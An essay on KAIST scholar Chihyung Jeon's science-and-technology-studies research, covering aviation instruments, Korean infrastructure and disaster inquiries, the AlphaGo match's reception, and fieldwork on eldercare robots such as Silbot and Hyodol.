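# Chihyung Jeon on robots, automation and AI in Korean society

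## Who Chihyung Jeon is and how they study technology

Chihyung Jeon (전치형) is a scholar of science and technology studies at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a research university in Daejeon, South Korea. Science and technology studies (STS) examines how people make, use and argue over science and technology. Jeon mainly studies the relationship between people and machines. Jeon's early writing is about pilots and their instruments. Since about 2016, Jeon has written mostly about robots and AI in South Korea and what Korean researchers, officials, companies and journalists expect of them.

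Jeon is an associate professor in KAIST's Graduate School of Science and Technology Policy. KAIST lists three research areas for Jeon: science, technology and society (STS); robot policy; and mobility studies, which examines how people and things move and who gets to do so. According to the Society of Fellows' profile *Chihyung Jeon*, Jeon trained in the history of technology and STS, held a Carson fellowship in environmental research in 2018, and is also affiliated with the KAIST Institute for Disaster Studies. SDF, a Korean public forum, introduced Jeon in *The World We've Never Experienced* (2020) as also a researcher at KAIST's Center for Anthropocene Studies, interested in how "human-like" technology affects human identity and relationships.

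Jeon also writes for readers outside universities. They are a founding member of *Epi*, a Korean-language quarterly on science, culture and politics published since 2017.

### What STS asks about a robot

Ema Arisa, an STS scholar at the University of Tokyo, puts the field's concern in terms a schoolchild can follow. In *Bunshin robot to no Tsukiaikata*, a short book about remotely operated robots, Ema (2024) asks readers, "How do we wish to live together in this society?" This broad question is easier to consider through one machine.

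Suppose a city gives an eighty-year-old widower a small robot that reminds him each morning to take his blood-pressure pill. An engineer will want to know whether he misses fewer pills. An STS scholar may want to know that too, but will also ask how the city came to treat missed pills as a job for a robot, what it stopped paying for to buy one, and who decides whether the scheme has worked.

Actor-network theory is an approach within STS that explains an outcome by tracing the people and things that jointly produce it. Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law developed it in the 1980s. Here the outcome is that the widower took his pill. Working backwards, the researcher finds a pharmacist who sorted the pills into daily packets, a welfare worker who entered the time for the reminder, a charger, a neighbour who noticed that the charger had come loose, and the widower, who chose to go along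 with the robot that morning. Without the welfare worker, the robot would speak at the wrong time or stay silent. The sentence "The robot reminded him" therefore summarizes a good deal of work, most of it done by people.

Critics of the approach often object that it puts a charger and a welfare worker on the same list, although only the worker has intentions or can answer for a mistake. Defenders reply that the list describes how something happened and leaves open who was responsible. The reply is fair, but a government that buys robots eventually needs to know who must answer for them, so a researcher who uses this approach and wants to advise on policy has to return to that question.

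Figuration is the way texts, images and institutions give "the human" a particular shape. To study it in the case of the pill robot, a researcher could look at the city's brochure and application form. The brochure might show an old man alone in a tidy room, smiling at the device, and the form might have a box for "forgetful" but none for "looks after a grandchild on weekdays". The researcher would ask what sort of person these materials assume and which real people do not fit. For this purpose, Jeon distinguishes "the human", an idea or category, from "human beings", who are embodied and mortal persons, but grants that the line is not absolute, since each may help to make the other. Jeon uses figuration mainly in a 2018 article about the "alpha human", the long-lived, technologically extended person whom Jeon finds imagined in Korean media, research and policy.

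### Pilots, instruments and a "robot observer"

Jeon was asking these questions before he wrote about Korean robots. *Flying Weather Men and Robot Observers* (2010) is a history of how American meteorologists measured the upper air between 1920 and 1940. They had earlier relied on kites, which the US Weather Bureau was flying regularly across the country by the late 1890s, according to NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. From the early 1920s to the end of the 1930s, they mainly used airplanes. A pilot took up a meteorograph, an instrument that records conditions such as temperature and pressure, and brought the record back down.

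Jeon argues that the meteorologists' seemingly well-defined task of getting more data faster was in practice a struggle with both the constantly moving air and the pilots, whose weather flights were dangerous. The two professions dealt with each other largely through the meteorograph. Jeon follows those dealings and finds that collecting data was tied to questions about professional identity, control of the scientific work, and the meaning of "automatic".

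People could easily disagree about whether the meteorograph was "automatic." It made its record without anyone holding the pen, but there was no record unless a pilot flew the instrument up, often in bad weather, and brought it back. The pilot could be described as a skilled observer or as someone who transported an observing device, and the choice matters a good deal for pride and authority.

At the end of the period, the radiosonde, a balloon-borne instrument that sends its readings down by radio, replaced the weather flights. Contemporaries called it the "robot observer". The word was in the popular press by July 1936, when a magazine ran the headline "'Robot' Weather Apparatus on Balloons Proves Worth" (Science News, 1936). According to Jeon, calling a small box with no arms or face a robot makes sense only in light of the history of the flights. The box took over a person's job, and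 people had already argued for some fifteen years over how much of that job was the person's.

*The Virtual Flier* (2015) is about the Link Trainer, a device for training pilots that writers often describe as the first successful flight simulator and sometimes as an early form of virtual reality. According to Ohio State University's *Singer Link*, Edwin Link, who worked in his father's piano and organ company in New York, designed it in his basement between 1927 and 1929. The US Army Air Corps pushed its development, and by the Second World War American, British and German pilots had trained in it.

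Jeon asks what the flight simulator was simulating, rather than how closely it matched real flight. Their answer is the cockpit, which was gradually filling up with instruments in those years. The trainer hardly simulated the conditions of the air. Students in it learned to read dials avidly and listen closely to signals, and so became a new category of flier, the "virtual flier" of the paper's title. Jeon concludes that simulators have helped shape who modern pilots and other machine operators are, by placing them in new spaces with new rules and relationships.

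The facts about the trainer support the first part of this argument. Ohio State University notes that it at first gave no visual feedback and was mainly used to familiarise pilots with instruments. It was therefore poorly suited to teaching them to fly by looking outside, though it did pitch and turn, which reproduced a little of the motion of flight. The larger conclusion is harder to establish from one device. Someone could object that the instruments changed the pilot and that the trainer only copied the cockpit. Jeon's account can answer a fair amount of that objection because it treats the trainer and the cockpit as parts of the same change. Working out how much the simulator itself contributed would still require a comparison, for example with pilots who learned instrument flying only in the air.

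Jeon has continued to write about aviation. "No Japanese in the Cockpit" (2019) examines race, culture and bodies in postwar relations between the United States and Japan.

### A highway, a stream and a ferry

A second group of Jeon's studies is about large technical projects and failures in South Korea. The earliest, *A Road to Modernization and Unification* (2010), places the construction of the Gyeongbu highway between Seoul and Busan within two national ambitions, modernization and the unification of Korea. According to K-Developedia, an online archive of Korean development, policymakers and the public had little enthusiasm for highways in the 1960s, and the money needed was almost prohibitive. The road became an active political issue when President Park Chung Hee made it a campaign promise in 1967, and its supporters then argued that it would speed up modernization.

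Between 2003 and 2005, Seoul demolished elevated highways and stripped off decades-old concrete to uncover 5.8 kilometres of the Cheonggyecheon, a stream in the city centre. Supporters saw an environmentally friendly jewel, while critics saw a giant fish tank with an artificial water supply. In *Restoring and Re-Restoring the Cheonggyecheon*, Jeon and Kang (2019) ask what "restoring" a stream could mean, without siding with either group. Designers had to decide how much nature and how much engineering would count as the original state, and officials had to choose which past to display. The officials chose a distant, dynastic past, and the more recent and contested history of rushed industrialization disappeared along with the concrete. The critics who then demanded a "re-restoration" had no better answer about which past to restore, and Jeon and Kang regard restoration as work that never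 ends.

Jeon used the Carson fellowship to study an even larger scheme, the Four Rivers Restoration Project of 2008 to 2012, and published an article in 2022 on the bicycle route along those rivers.

The work on the ferry *Sewol* is the most directly political. The ship sank on 16 April 2014 and 304 people died, most of them high-school students on a school trip. KAIST founded its disaster institute in the aftermath. Jeon and the American historian of disaster Scott Gabriel Knowles interviewed people about the first special commission of inquiry in the summer of 2017, and described what they learned in a newspaper column, Knowles and Jeon (2018), *What should the second Sewol investigation commission Do?*

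They describe a commission deadlocked from its first meeting. Political and legal bodies with opposed views of the sinking had each recommended some of the seventeen commissioners. Those from the ruling party's side wanted to review earlier reports and correct errors, while those recommended by the opposition and the families wanted to investigate everything afresh. The commission could not agree on a plan, so it worked through individual cases that families submitted, a method it took from earlier commissions on suspicious deaths under South Korea's authoritarian governments. The method suited separate acts of political violence but not a shipwreck with many connected causes, and the investigators often lost sight of the sinking as a whole. The government shut the commission down in mid-2016, before it had produced a final report.

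Jeon, Knowles and Park (2022), in *Disaster (continued)*, draw the stronger conclusion that the inquiry continued the disaster it was supposed to close. It added to the families' suffering and revived memories of state violence from earlier generations. They also observe that problems that seem technical and straightforward often turn out to have deep historical roots and to be bitterly contested, which could also apply to the stream and the weather flights.

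In their column, Knowles and Jeon distinguish the work of prosecutors and auditors from that of a disaster commission, a distinction that also matters for machines. Prosecutors and auditors, they write, can deal reasonably well with who broke a rule, who ordered it and who should go to prison, provided nobody above them interferes. A disaster commission, in their view, should find out what happened, how it became possible and what has to change. This division is a practical answer to the complaint that actor-network theory excuses those responsible, because one body can trace everything that contributed to an outcome while another assigns blame. The first *Sewol* commission is evidence that the two jobs do not stay so separate, since some of its members feared from the start that its real purpose was to discredit the president.

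In both the *Sewol* studies and the robot studies, Jeon rarely studies only the device, whether it is a ship, a simulator or a robot, and also looks at the people, rules and institutions around it. The two sets of studies otherwise have little in common in subject, and their methods differ. The *Sewol* research uses interviews about a commission, while the robot research often uses observation of classes and homes. The book 호흡공동체 (roughly, "a community of breathing") extends this approach to the air that people share, with the pandemic and extreme heat among its subjects.

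### The writing on robots and AI

KAIST lists nine journal articles by Jeon on robots or AI, published between August 2017 and April 2024. Jeon wrote two of them alone. Heesun Shin, who began working with Jeon as a student, co-wrote five.

Three of those five deal with older people: a general 2018 article on how they and robots meet, a 2020 study of Silbot, which teaches group classes meant to help prevent dementia, and the 2024 study of Hyodol, a doll-shaped robot for people who live alone. Jeon and Shin wrote another with Miryang Kang in 2021, about wearable walking robots. The fifth is about a very typical question for Jeon, whether the robots, fast mobile networks and virtual reality on show at the 2018 Winter Olympics in PyeongChang threatened the value of human movement.

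Jeon's work includes much more fieldwork than survey research. The surveys appear in two articles led by Gabriel Lima, one about whether people would grant rights to AI systems and robots, and the other about the wish to punish them. A survey can measure an attitude across many more respondents than fieldwork in one classroom, but fieldwork can show what people do when a robot mishears them. People can't reliably report that on a questionnaire about machines they have never met.

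Jeon's books for general readers include one whose English title SDF gives as *The Role of Humans: Getting to the Heart of Science*, another on forecasts of the future, and essays on people and robots. An earlier, shorter piece, "A Good Life in Asia with Robots?", came out in Hong Kong in 2016, the year the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul.

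## AlphaGo and forecasts of Korea's technological future

Between 9 and 15 March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go professional Lee Sedol four games to one in a Seoul hotel. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Before 2015, the best programs had reached only amateur level on a full-sized board, and some experts thought a win against a top professional was ten years away. Lee, a national hero with eighteen international titles, predicted that he would win by a landslide.

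DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo's neural networks to match the moves in about 160,000 games between strong amateurs. The program then played enormous numbers of games against copies of itself and adjusted its play to favour moves that led to wins. During a game, it searched ahead through possible moves and chose the one with the best estimated chance of winning, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty points, so some of its moves looked like mistakes to commentators.

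When AlphaGo was two games ahead in the match, Lynn described palpable shock in Go circles, where the top professionals had been as confident as Lee. The shock soon spread well beyond Go. On 17 March, two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced that it would invest one trillion won (about 860 million dollars) in AI research over five years.

Koreans called the episode the "AlphaGo shock" and often paired the phrase with "Fourth Industrial Revolution". The World Economic Forum had promoted the idea of this revolution just before the match, claiming that AI, robotics and connected devices would change the economy as deeply as steam or electricity had. *"AlphaGo Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) compares expert and media expectations before and after the match and argues that both phrases were useful because they were vague. A laboratory that wanted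 research money and a school that sold coding lessons could both invoke the Fourth Industrial Revolution without agreeing on what it was. Maeng calls this a "strategic misunderstanding" that helped people expand the existing discussion of AI.

### What the staging did

In *포스트휴먼은 어떻게 오는가* ("How does the posthuman come?"), Jeon (2017) asks how such machines come to have a place in society, rather than what they can do. A "posthuman" here is anything people think has gone beyond the ordinary human, whether a program or a person with a machine attached. Jeon compares the Go match with the Cybathlon, an October 2016 contest in Zurich where disabled people competed using assistive devices such as powered prostheses and wearable walking robots.

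The method comes from the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, who studied how seventeenth-century English experimenters turned an event in one room into an accepted fact. The experimenters needed an apparatus, the air pump (a "material technology"); a style of reporting that let absent readers feel they had been there (a "literary technology"); and rules about who counted as a witness and how to disagree (a "social technology"). Jeon looks for the same three things at the two events of 2016: the equipment that makes up the posthuman, the language people use to make sense of it, and the networks and institutions that let it keep working after the event.

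The details of the match fit the framework well. AlphaGo ran on servers in the United States, while Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, sat opposite Lee in Seoul and placed its stones. The chair, the clock and Huang's hand let people see a computation on more than a thousand processors as an opponent. Live commentators interpreted its moves, and afterwards the Korea Baduk Association (baduk is the Korean name for Go) awarded AlphaGo an honorary ninth dan, the highest rank, for its "sincere efforts" to master the game. With the award, the association was deciding what standing to give a program, which the 4–1 score alone did not determine. That December the magazine *Weekly Chosun* ran an article on AlphaGo and Korean AI under the heading "Person of the Year". Jeon points out that Koreans almost never use *inmul*, the word for "person" in that heading, for anything nonhuman.

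At the Cybathlon, each competitor was a person together with a device, so it would have made little sense to ask whether the human or the machine had won. In Seoul, a human sat across the board from the machine's representative, so people did ask that question. Go can also be played by human-machine pairs, as in a May 2017 game that DeepMind staged in China with a professional and a copy of AlphaGo on each side. The interesting question there was which pair worked better together.

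Feenberg (2016), in *Rational Play*, gives another reason to be cautious about the comparison. A game of Go has exact rules and a clear result, but it is also a social event with "meta-rules" such as sportsmanship. In game five, for example, the rules called for a random draw for colours, but Lee asked to play black because he had just won with white and thought a win with black would be worth more. This is the kind of request people make when they play each other, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed to it.

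AlphaGo's win did not depend on the staging. The program had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 without a public spectacle, and it beat Lee under ordinary rules. But the staging explains why one player's loss to a strong Go program seemed like a defeat for humanity.

Another Korean paper from the same summer, *알파고 사례 연구* (2017) ("AlphaGo case study"), treats the match as an extended Turing test. In Alan Turing's original game, an interrogator questions two hidden players, one trying to mislead and the other trying to help, and has to work out which is which. Turing proposed giving the misleading player's part to a machine. In this reading, AlphaGo played that part, Lee played the truthful human, and the spectators were the interrogators. The paper adopts the sociologist Harry Collins's idea that intelligence is social, so that the test separates members of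 a society from non-members. The outcome therefore depends on the spectators' approval, not on how well AlphaGo performed.

Jeon would agree that recognition matters more than performance. But spectators judge a Turing test in the moment, using what they already know about people, while Jeon is more concerned with how institutions later decide which posthumans to admit and on what terms. The Turing reading also fits the event awkwardly, because everyone in Seoul knew which player was the machine, and Turing's interrogator does not. Lee remarked after the first game that AlphaGo had made a move no human would have made. If the test was whether spectators could tell the difference, AlphaGo arguably failed it, even though it won the match.

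### The alpha human and the Korean

Jeon's 2018 article, *The Alpha Human versus the Korean*, broadens the question from two events to Korea's national self-image. It is Jeon's main study of figuration and compares two figures.

Biomedicine, AI and robotics give the alpha human a very long, perhaps endless, life. On 1 January 2016, more than two months before the AlphaGo match, the broadcaster JTBC announced that the "alpha human" was coming, so the name did not come from AlphaGo. On 1 April the public broadcaster KBS followed with the "alpha age", in a series about living to 120. Jeon also draws on an article by Korean robotics researchers about the robots of 2045, forecasts from the Seoul Institute and the Korea Internet and Security Agency, and 2018 press reports on the arrival in Korea of a service that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them.

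The other figure, "the Korean", is struggling to survive. Jeon describes this figure using indicators of fertility, inequality and suicide, and reports of how people of different generations live. In August 2014 newspapers reported that Koreans would be extinct by 2750 if the birth rate did not change. By 2018, journalists had counted thirty deaths connected with the mass layoffs at the carmaker Ssangyong. Young people spoke of "Hell Joseon", after the dynasty that once ruled Korea, and of leaving the country. The newspaper *Hankyoreh* found one 29-year-old who had left and was working on farms in Australia. On the same day that JTBC presented the alpha human, the newspaper *Kyunghyang Shinmun* published a "Declaration on the Doomed Nation".

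Jeon then argues that the networks that produce the alpha human exclude or displace the Korean. The alpha human therefore has no context. It leaves out who will pay for the extra decades and how people who are poor and alone at seventy will live through them. For Jeon, such a figure can offer individuals an escape into a technological future, but it has "no vision for collective action".

The material supports this vivid contrast, but it gives less support to a judgement on policy, because television documentaries do not decide how public money is spent. To show that the image of the alpha human distorts policy, we would need to know what public spending followed it and what that spending displaced. The trillion won announced after AlphaGo is an obvious place to look, but a government can spend heavily on both AI and pensions.

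The Korean is also a selective figure. The extinction date of 2750 assumes that one birth rate will hold for more than seven centuries, which is almost as speculative as the robots of 2045. Jeon calls both the Korean and the alpha human figurations, so the article is consistent, but the Korean therefore can't simply stand for reality in contrast to the fantasy of the alpha human.

The word "only" is probably the weakest part of the conclusion, because people can also pursue longer life together, through collective projects such as vaccination and public health insurance. Jeon's criticism works best against visions of longevity that omit the question of distribution. It then becomes the more modest claim that a programme about living to 120 leaves out much of what its viewers most need to know if it doesn't cover poverty in old age.

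### Forecasts as tools

Jeon's article draws on the sociology of expectations, a branch of STS that studies how forecasts affect the present. A forecast can attract money and allies long before anyone knows whether it is right. Jeon and the historian of science Sungook Hong examined failed technological forecasts in a 2019 book, *미래는 오지 않는다* ("The future does not come"), with a subtitle about how science and technology monopolise the future. According to SDF's 2020 summary of his position, Jeon objects to letting either hopes or fears about human-like technology have too much influence on how people think about their future.

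Choi (2017), who directed the technology preparations for the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, presented the Games as a testbed that would put Korea at the forefront of the Fourth Industrial Revolution. According to Kazinform's *PyeongChang Olympics to showcase advanced robots*, the industry ministry planned for 85 robots of eleven kinds, including guides that spoke four languages and machines that painted murals, and a humanoid from KAIST was to carry the torch. The Games also had a trial 5G mobile network, and Samsung offered a virtual-reality ski ride that visitors took sitting down.

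Jeon's paper on the Games and the value of human movement, written with Sungeun Kim and Heesun Shin, appeared that December in a journal of the philosophy of sport, according to KAIST. The Olympics are a good setting for examining that value because spectators care that a person is doing the moving. A robot that skied faster than the champion would not deserve the medal. The value of human movement is harder to judge outside sport, where many people would gladly let a machine carry things for them.

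The experts who expected humans to remain better at Go for another decade underestimated AlphaGo, as did Lee, who predicted he would win by a landslide. Anyone sceptical of technological forecasts has to count such errors as well as the forecasts that promised too much.

### Physical AI and the shrinking workforce

By 2026 Korean policymakers and companies were using a new phrase, "physical AI", for AI that works in the world through robots and other autonomous machines. The carmaker Hyundai planned to use Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, in its manufacturing, and Hyundai's union strongly objected. Jeon's 2018 article predates this dispute, and the comparison that follows is not Jeon's.

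The argument for physical AI starts from the same falling birth rate that defines Jeon's Korean. If fewer workers have to support more retirees, each worker must produce more or living standards will fall. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, makes the economic case in *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge*. Korean output per hour is about 70 to 75 per cent of the American level, and its annual growth has fallen from above 3 per cent in the early 2000s to around 1 per cent. China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2023. ITIF argues that if Korean firms hold back, investment, production and jobs will go elsewhere. Mass job losses had not appeared by February 2026. ITIF cites an OECD analysis that found no clear evidence of lower overall employment, though it did find some pressure on younger workers and routine jobs.

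This is a serious argument, and much of Jeon's criticism of the alpha human doesn't apply to it. The physical AI proposal concerns a particular country with a particular shortage, and its promised benefits, such as sustainable public finances, are collective.

By ITIF's own figures, however, Korea already had 1,012 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023, the highest density in the world, and productivity growth slowed anyway. Productivity is weakest in services, which employ about two-thirds of workers. Supporters can answer that growth would have been even slower without the robots, and that the new machines can work outside factories. In an interview for The Asia Business Daily's *Physical AI*, Seo Yongseok, who directs a research centre on future strategy at KAIST, lists logistics, construction, farming and caregiving among the fields they are entering.

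Seo accepts that population decline makes the technology look more like a necessity than an option, but worries much more than ITIF about who will be harmed. Firms that cannot easily dismiss staff stop hiring instead, so young people suffer first. Seo expects many remaining jobs to resemble an orchestra conductor's, with one person directing several machines, so not many people will be needed. Companies also risk losing skills, such as an experienced worker's ability to judge a temperature from the colour of a flame, and cannot easily get such workers back after letting them go.

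So a policy meant to make up for a shortage of young workers could leave the existing ones with fewer job openings. Jeon found this generation talking about Hell Joseon, and insecure work is unlikely to encourage them to have children. Seo wants agreement on how to share the costs, including a discussion of basic income as part of a "new social contract". ITIF supports temporary help with retraining but rejects permanent basic income. Productivity statistics cannot settle that disagreement. Jeon's question about collective action is quite relevant here, and Seo asks it while taking the technology seriously.

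### How much depends on what machines can do

Some of Jeon's argument has to change because AI has advanced far since 2016. AlphaGo could only play Go, but Seo can take for granted systems that write, plan and analyse, and robots that sense, judge and act.

Jeon's attention to the people behind the machine is the part of his argument most vulnerable to technical progress. AlphaGo learned from human games, but in October 2017, two months after Jeon's article on the posthuman appeared, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. There were still engineers behind its moves, but no amateur players, so the human contribution to a machine's performance has to be assessed for each system. Jeon's charge that the alpha human is a fantasy is also provisional. Nobody is immortal, but if AI speeds up medicine enough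 to add decades to life, his objection will have to rest on who receives those decades.

The questions about recognition depend much less on capability, but they become more urgent as capability grows. No one loses anything when a program receives an honorary Go rank. When a robot can do a caregiver's or a welder's job, deciding its place in the workforce affects wages, training and responsibility for accidents, and showing that the robot works is not enough to make that decision.

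## Robots that teach older Koreans and keep them company

Local governments and health centres in South Korea have used robots with older people since the early 2010s. Jeon and Shin have studied two of these robots, the classroom robot Silbot and the doll Hyodol. In both cases they pay particular attention to mediators, people such as caregivers and instructors whose work enables users and robots to interact.

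### Silbot and its instructors

The Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a government research institute, developed Silbot in 2011. The same machine taught English to schoolchildren under the name Engkey, using different software. In a Silbot class, the robot introduces a memory or number game and the students answer on tablets. Software passes their scores to the robot, which plays praise or encouragement. The robot may also show a picture of the brain region that the game supposedly strengthens.

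For *When Robots Meet the Elderly* (2018), Shin and Jeon visited Silbot classes at a public health centre in Suwon, near Seoul, five times between May and September 2017. Groups of eight students met for two hours a week for twelve weeks. The city advertised Silbot as the teacher, but a human instructor charged it, switched it on and operated it. The instructor also repeated its stiff, mechanical speech two or three times for students who were hard of hearing. She or he explained the rules and the point of each game, steered students towards the answer and taught them to use the tablets. Shin and Jeon argue that, given all this work, Silbot looks more like a teaching aid than a teacher.

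One instructor told Shin and Jeon that a class could have much the same effect without Silbot. They respond that the instructor and the robot depended on each other, because without the robot the instructor would have had no reason to enter that classroom. Their response explains how the class came to exist, but it leaves open whether the robot taught the students anything the instructor could not have taught with a projector.

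The 2018 article also analyses three television programmes that introduced robots to older people, or to a celebrity made up to look old. In one, JTBC sent a wheeled robot to fetch rice wine for a group of village women who were frying pancakes. The crew taped a tray to the robot's hands, and three people controlled its arms, wheels and speech. When the women didn't hear its line about the wonderful smell, the presenter repeated it, joked that the robot couldn't smell anything, and got a laugh. On MBC's *Future Diary*, the hosts sat on either side of a robot that was about as capable, but instead of trying to give its lines meaning, they complained that the lines never improved. The robot contributed little after its opening lines. The robots and formats differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Shin and Jeon's view that the people nearby can matter as much as the technology.

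*Talking Over the Robot* (2018), a conference paper that became a journal article in 2020, calls the classroom version of this work "strained collaboration". The instructor works with the robot while making up for its limited functions and social awkwardness. The collaboration is strained because nobody has settled whether Silbot is a teacher, which the instructor should let finish speaking, or a teaching instrument, which the instructor can talk over. In practice, instructors talked over it. That kept the lesson moving but played down the robot's ability to interact, which was supposed to be the attraction of the class.

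### What the trials measured

Medical researchers have evaluated Silbot very differently. Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2015), in *Structural Brain Changes after Traditional and Robot-Assisted Multi-Domain Cognitive Training*, ran a randomised trial with 85 healthy volunteers aged 60 or over. (The second author is Seun Jeon, not Chihyung Jeon.) They assigned 24 people to training with Silbot and another robot, 24 to traditional training and 37 to no training. The trained groups met for 90 minutes a day, five days a week, for twelve weeks. The main outcome was change in the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which thins with age. The robot group's cortex thinned less than the traditional group's in one region, the anterior cingulate cortex.

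*The Humanoid Robot Sil-Bot in a Cognitive Training Program* (Park, Jung and Lee, 2021) reports a later trial that compared the mental performance of 45 people who trained with Silbot, 45 who used a paper-and-pencil programme and 45 who did neither. After twelve one-hour sessions, the robot group's average score on a 30-point screening test had risen from 25.3 to 26.6, while the other two groups showed no significant change.

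A randomised trial can show whether people who attend one kind of class do better on average than people who attend another. Shin and Jeon's field study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether Silbot slows mental decline. But it does describe who did what in the classroom, which matters for interpreting the trials because both also had a person in the room with the robot. Kim and colleagues list this person as an "assistant" in the robot classes and an "instructor" in the traditional ones. The assistant chose the programs and repeated instructions when necessary.

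The groups also differed in several ways besides the robot. In the 2015 trial, the robot group used tablets, got immediate individual feedback and heard who had won that day, while the traditional group used paper and got feedback as a group. In the 2021 trial, the 45 people in the robot group trained in eight teams and the 45 in the paper group trained in six, so people in the robot group may have had more attention from their instructors.

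Shin and Jeon say before-and-after measurements are incomplete if they ignore the mediators. This limits what a city can conclude from the trial results but doesn't refute them. A city that bought the robot and spent less on the instructor would be running a class that neither trial tested. A better trial would give two groups the same tablets, games and instructor, and give only one group a robot.

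### How Hyodol enters a home

Hyodol is a soft doll shaped like a child of about seven. Its name combines *hyo*, the Korean word for devotion to one's parents, with "doll". It responds to touch, plays songs, quizzes and religious chants, and reminds users about pills, meals and appointments.

The company Hyodol released the robot of the same name in 2017. Shin and Jeon put the number distributed at almost 6,000 in *What hinders robotic care?* (2022) and at more than 10,000 two years later. Public welfare institutions distributed over 90 per cent of the robots and still own them, so users may not sell them or give them away. One Seoul district distributed 225 with a budget of 200 million won, or about 890,000 won each. Sales rose sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials wanted care without human contact. At a ceremony in April 2021, the mayor of Asan described meeting Hyodol as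 safer and "more helpful" than meeting one's children and grandchildren.

For *The Robotic Multi-Care Network* (2024), Shin and Jeon followed the robots from 2020 onwards. They attended staff training, presentation ceremonies, meetings at health centres and installations in homes, and interviewed company staff, managers, caregivers and older people. They use the term "robotic multi-care network" for the caregivers, managers, company staff, relatives and devices that together look after an older person who has a robot. They take the word "network" from actor-network theory.

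At a training session in the rural county of Hongseong, six welfare workers installed the Hyodol app on their phones, created accounts and scanned a code on each robot. This let them change the robot's settings, see how often its user touched it, and receive an alert if it sensed no movement for a while. It also made them responsible for the robot. The company's instructor, whom the article calls Jong-Su, told them to handle common complaints themselves by explaining the robot again, since most complaints came from inexperience rather than defects.

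That afternoon Jong-Su and one of the workers, Yeon, took a Hyodol to Sun-Oak, a woman in her eighties whose grandson was about to leave for military service. (These names are also pseudonyms.) Yeon asked Sun-Oak whether she went to church or temple, when her real birthday was, and when she slept, ate and took her medicine. Yeon entered the answers in the app. Sun-Oak only glanced at the doll. Yeon got her to hold it for a photograph, which completed the registration, and then switched it on.

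Yeon and Jong-Su had Sun-Oak press one of Hyodol's ears for popular songs and the other for a game about the past. The robot played a question about her childhood, and one of the visitors repeated it, adding, "Hyodol is asking." Sun-Oak told them that she had been a well-cared-for only daughter with three brothers, and that one of them had gone to the best college in town. "Really? In those days?" a visitor replied. Hyodol could not have replied this way, because the model in the study had no two-way communication and only played its next recorded question. When Sun-Oak pressed the ear again, the robot stopped in the middle of a question. The visitors had made a series of recordings feel like a conversation. Before leaving, they put the doll in the most visible place in the house.

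An app function called "forwarding" lets more people join. At the next house, Kang-Min, the son of an 88-year-old woman named Gye-Hak, was suspicious of the visitors and worried that the medicine alarm would ring endlessly. He relaxed when Jong-Su explained that the doll would just talk, and cheered up when he heard that he could use the app too. Yeon then gave him access, so he could remotely follow his mother's movements and her use of the robot, and send her voice messages through it. A home-visit caregiver, a manager and the company's staff normally had access already, so at least four parties could check on her.

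The extra people help tell false alarms from real ones. If a user dresses her Hyodol in a thick jacket that covers the infrared motion sensor on its neck, the system registers no movement and her name turns from green to red on the caregiver's app. It would also turn red if she had collapsed on the floor, so someone has to phone her or go to the house to find out. If the caregiver misses the alert, the manager may notice it. Shin and Jeon report that many red marks are false alarms from covered or upside-down robots, but some are real. Caregivers may cause some of the false alarms themselves, because they often suggest ways of dressing the doll to help users grow fond of it.

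Some users grow very fond of their Hyodol. Eun-Jeong, who was 84 and had suffered from severe depression, comforted hers when it played a line about a nightmare, although she knew that "its mouth is stitched" and that the voice came from a device inside. Others treat it as a way to reach people. A social worker told the researchers about a man who recorded a message on his Hyodol saying that he wanted to die that day. The staff heard it the next day, phoned him and got no answer, then rushed over and found that he was out feeding pigeons. The social workers thought he had wanted attention from staff who seemed too busy to talk. The delay also showed a risk of relying on the system.

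### How the network breaks down

Hyodol uploads data every ten minutes and doesn't respond to touch while uploading, which can spoil the sense of company. It is also taken away for about a week for repairs, cleaning or battery changes, and some users are reluctant to let it go.

Many operational problems come from unfamiliarity. Users turn the volume down by accident or push the charger into the wrong socket, then report that the robot is broken. Caregivers who don't know how to silence the app get alerts after working hours.

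Money is probably the most serious constraint, and fixing it doesn't require better technology. Government funding usually lasts for two fiscal years, after which the data connection and repairs stop. Many users have very low incomes and could hardly pay for them. The programme encourages lonely people to treat the robot as a grandchild, but when the funding ends, the institution can look for donations, leave the user with a disconnected doll, or take it back.

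The institutional weakness is in the caregivers' working conditions. They are mostly women in their forties and fifties on temporary contracts, and when a contract ends, a newcomer has to learn the app and take over the robot. The robots also give caregivers more work, such as handling breakdowns and finding a new recipient when a user dies. According to Shin and Jeon, caregivers and managers were willing to continue anyway because they had seen how much pleasure the robots gave.

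### Does the robot replace anyone?

Shin and Jeon conclude that Hyodol redistributes care work rather than replacing caregivers. They write that "robotic care is always multi-care," and cite similar findings from other countries. James Wright found that staff and residents at a Japanese care home resisted relying on a lifting machine because they valued human touch, and Martin Chevallier watched caregivers in a French nursing home work to interest residents in Paro, a robot seal.

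The fieldwork strongly supports the claim that the robots need people. It gives less support to the claim that they don't replace people, because that also depends on how many older people each caregiver looks after. On average, home-visit caregivers phone each older person twice a week and visit once. If a city cut the visits after distributing robots, or assigned more people to each caregiver, it could employ fewer caregivers even though every robot still needed one. Shin and Jeon do not report caseloads or hours before and after the robots arrived. They also don't say how many interviews they did, so it is hard to judge how common the experiences they describe are.

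The study measures no health outcomes either. Eun-Jeong's caregiver said that her face had brightened, but this doesn't show what would have happened if she had received more visits instead. Company sources supplied the figure that 73 per cent of recipients kept using the robot and the finding that about half the institutions bought more after a first trial. The repeat orders suggest that managers were satisfied, although they can often buy the robots with outside money. The researchers also relied on the company for access, and its instructor took part in both installations they describe. They still reported faults and complaints, but people may be more patient with a robot when its maker's representative is in the room.

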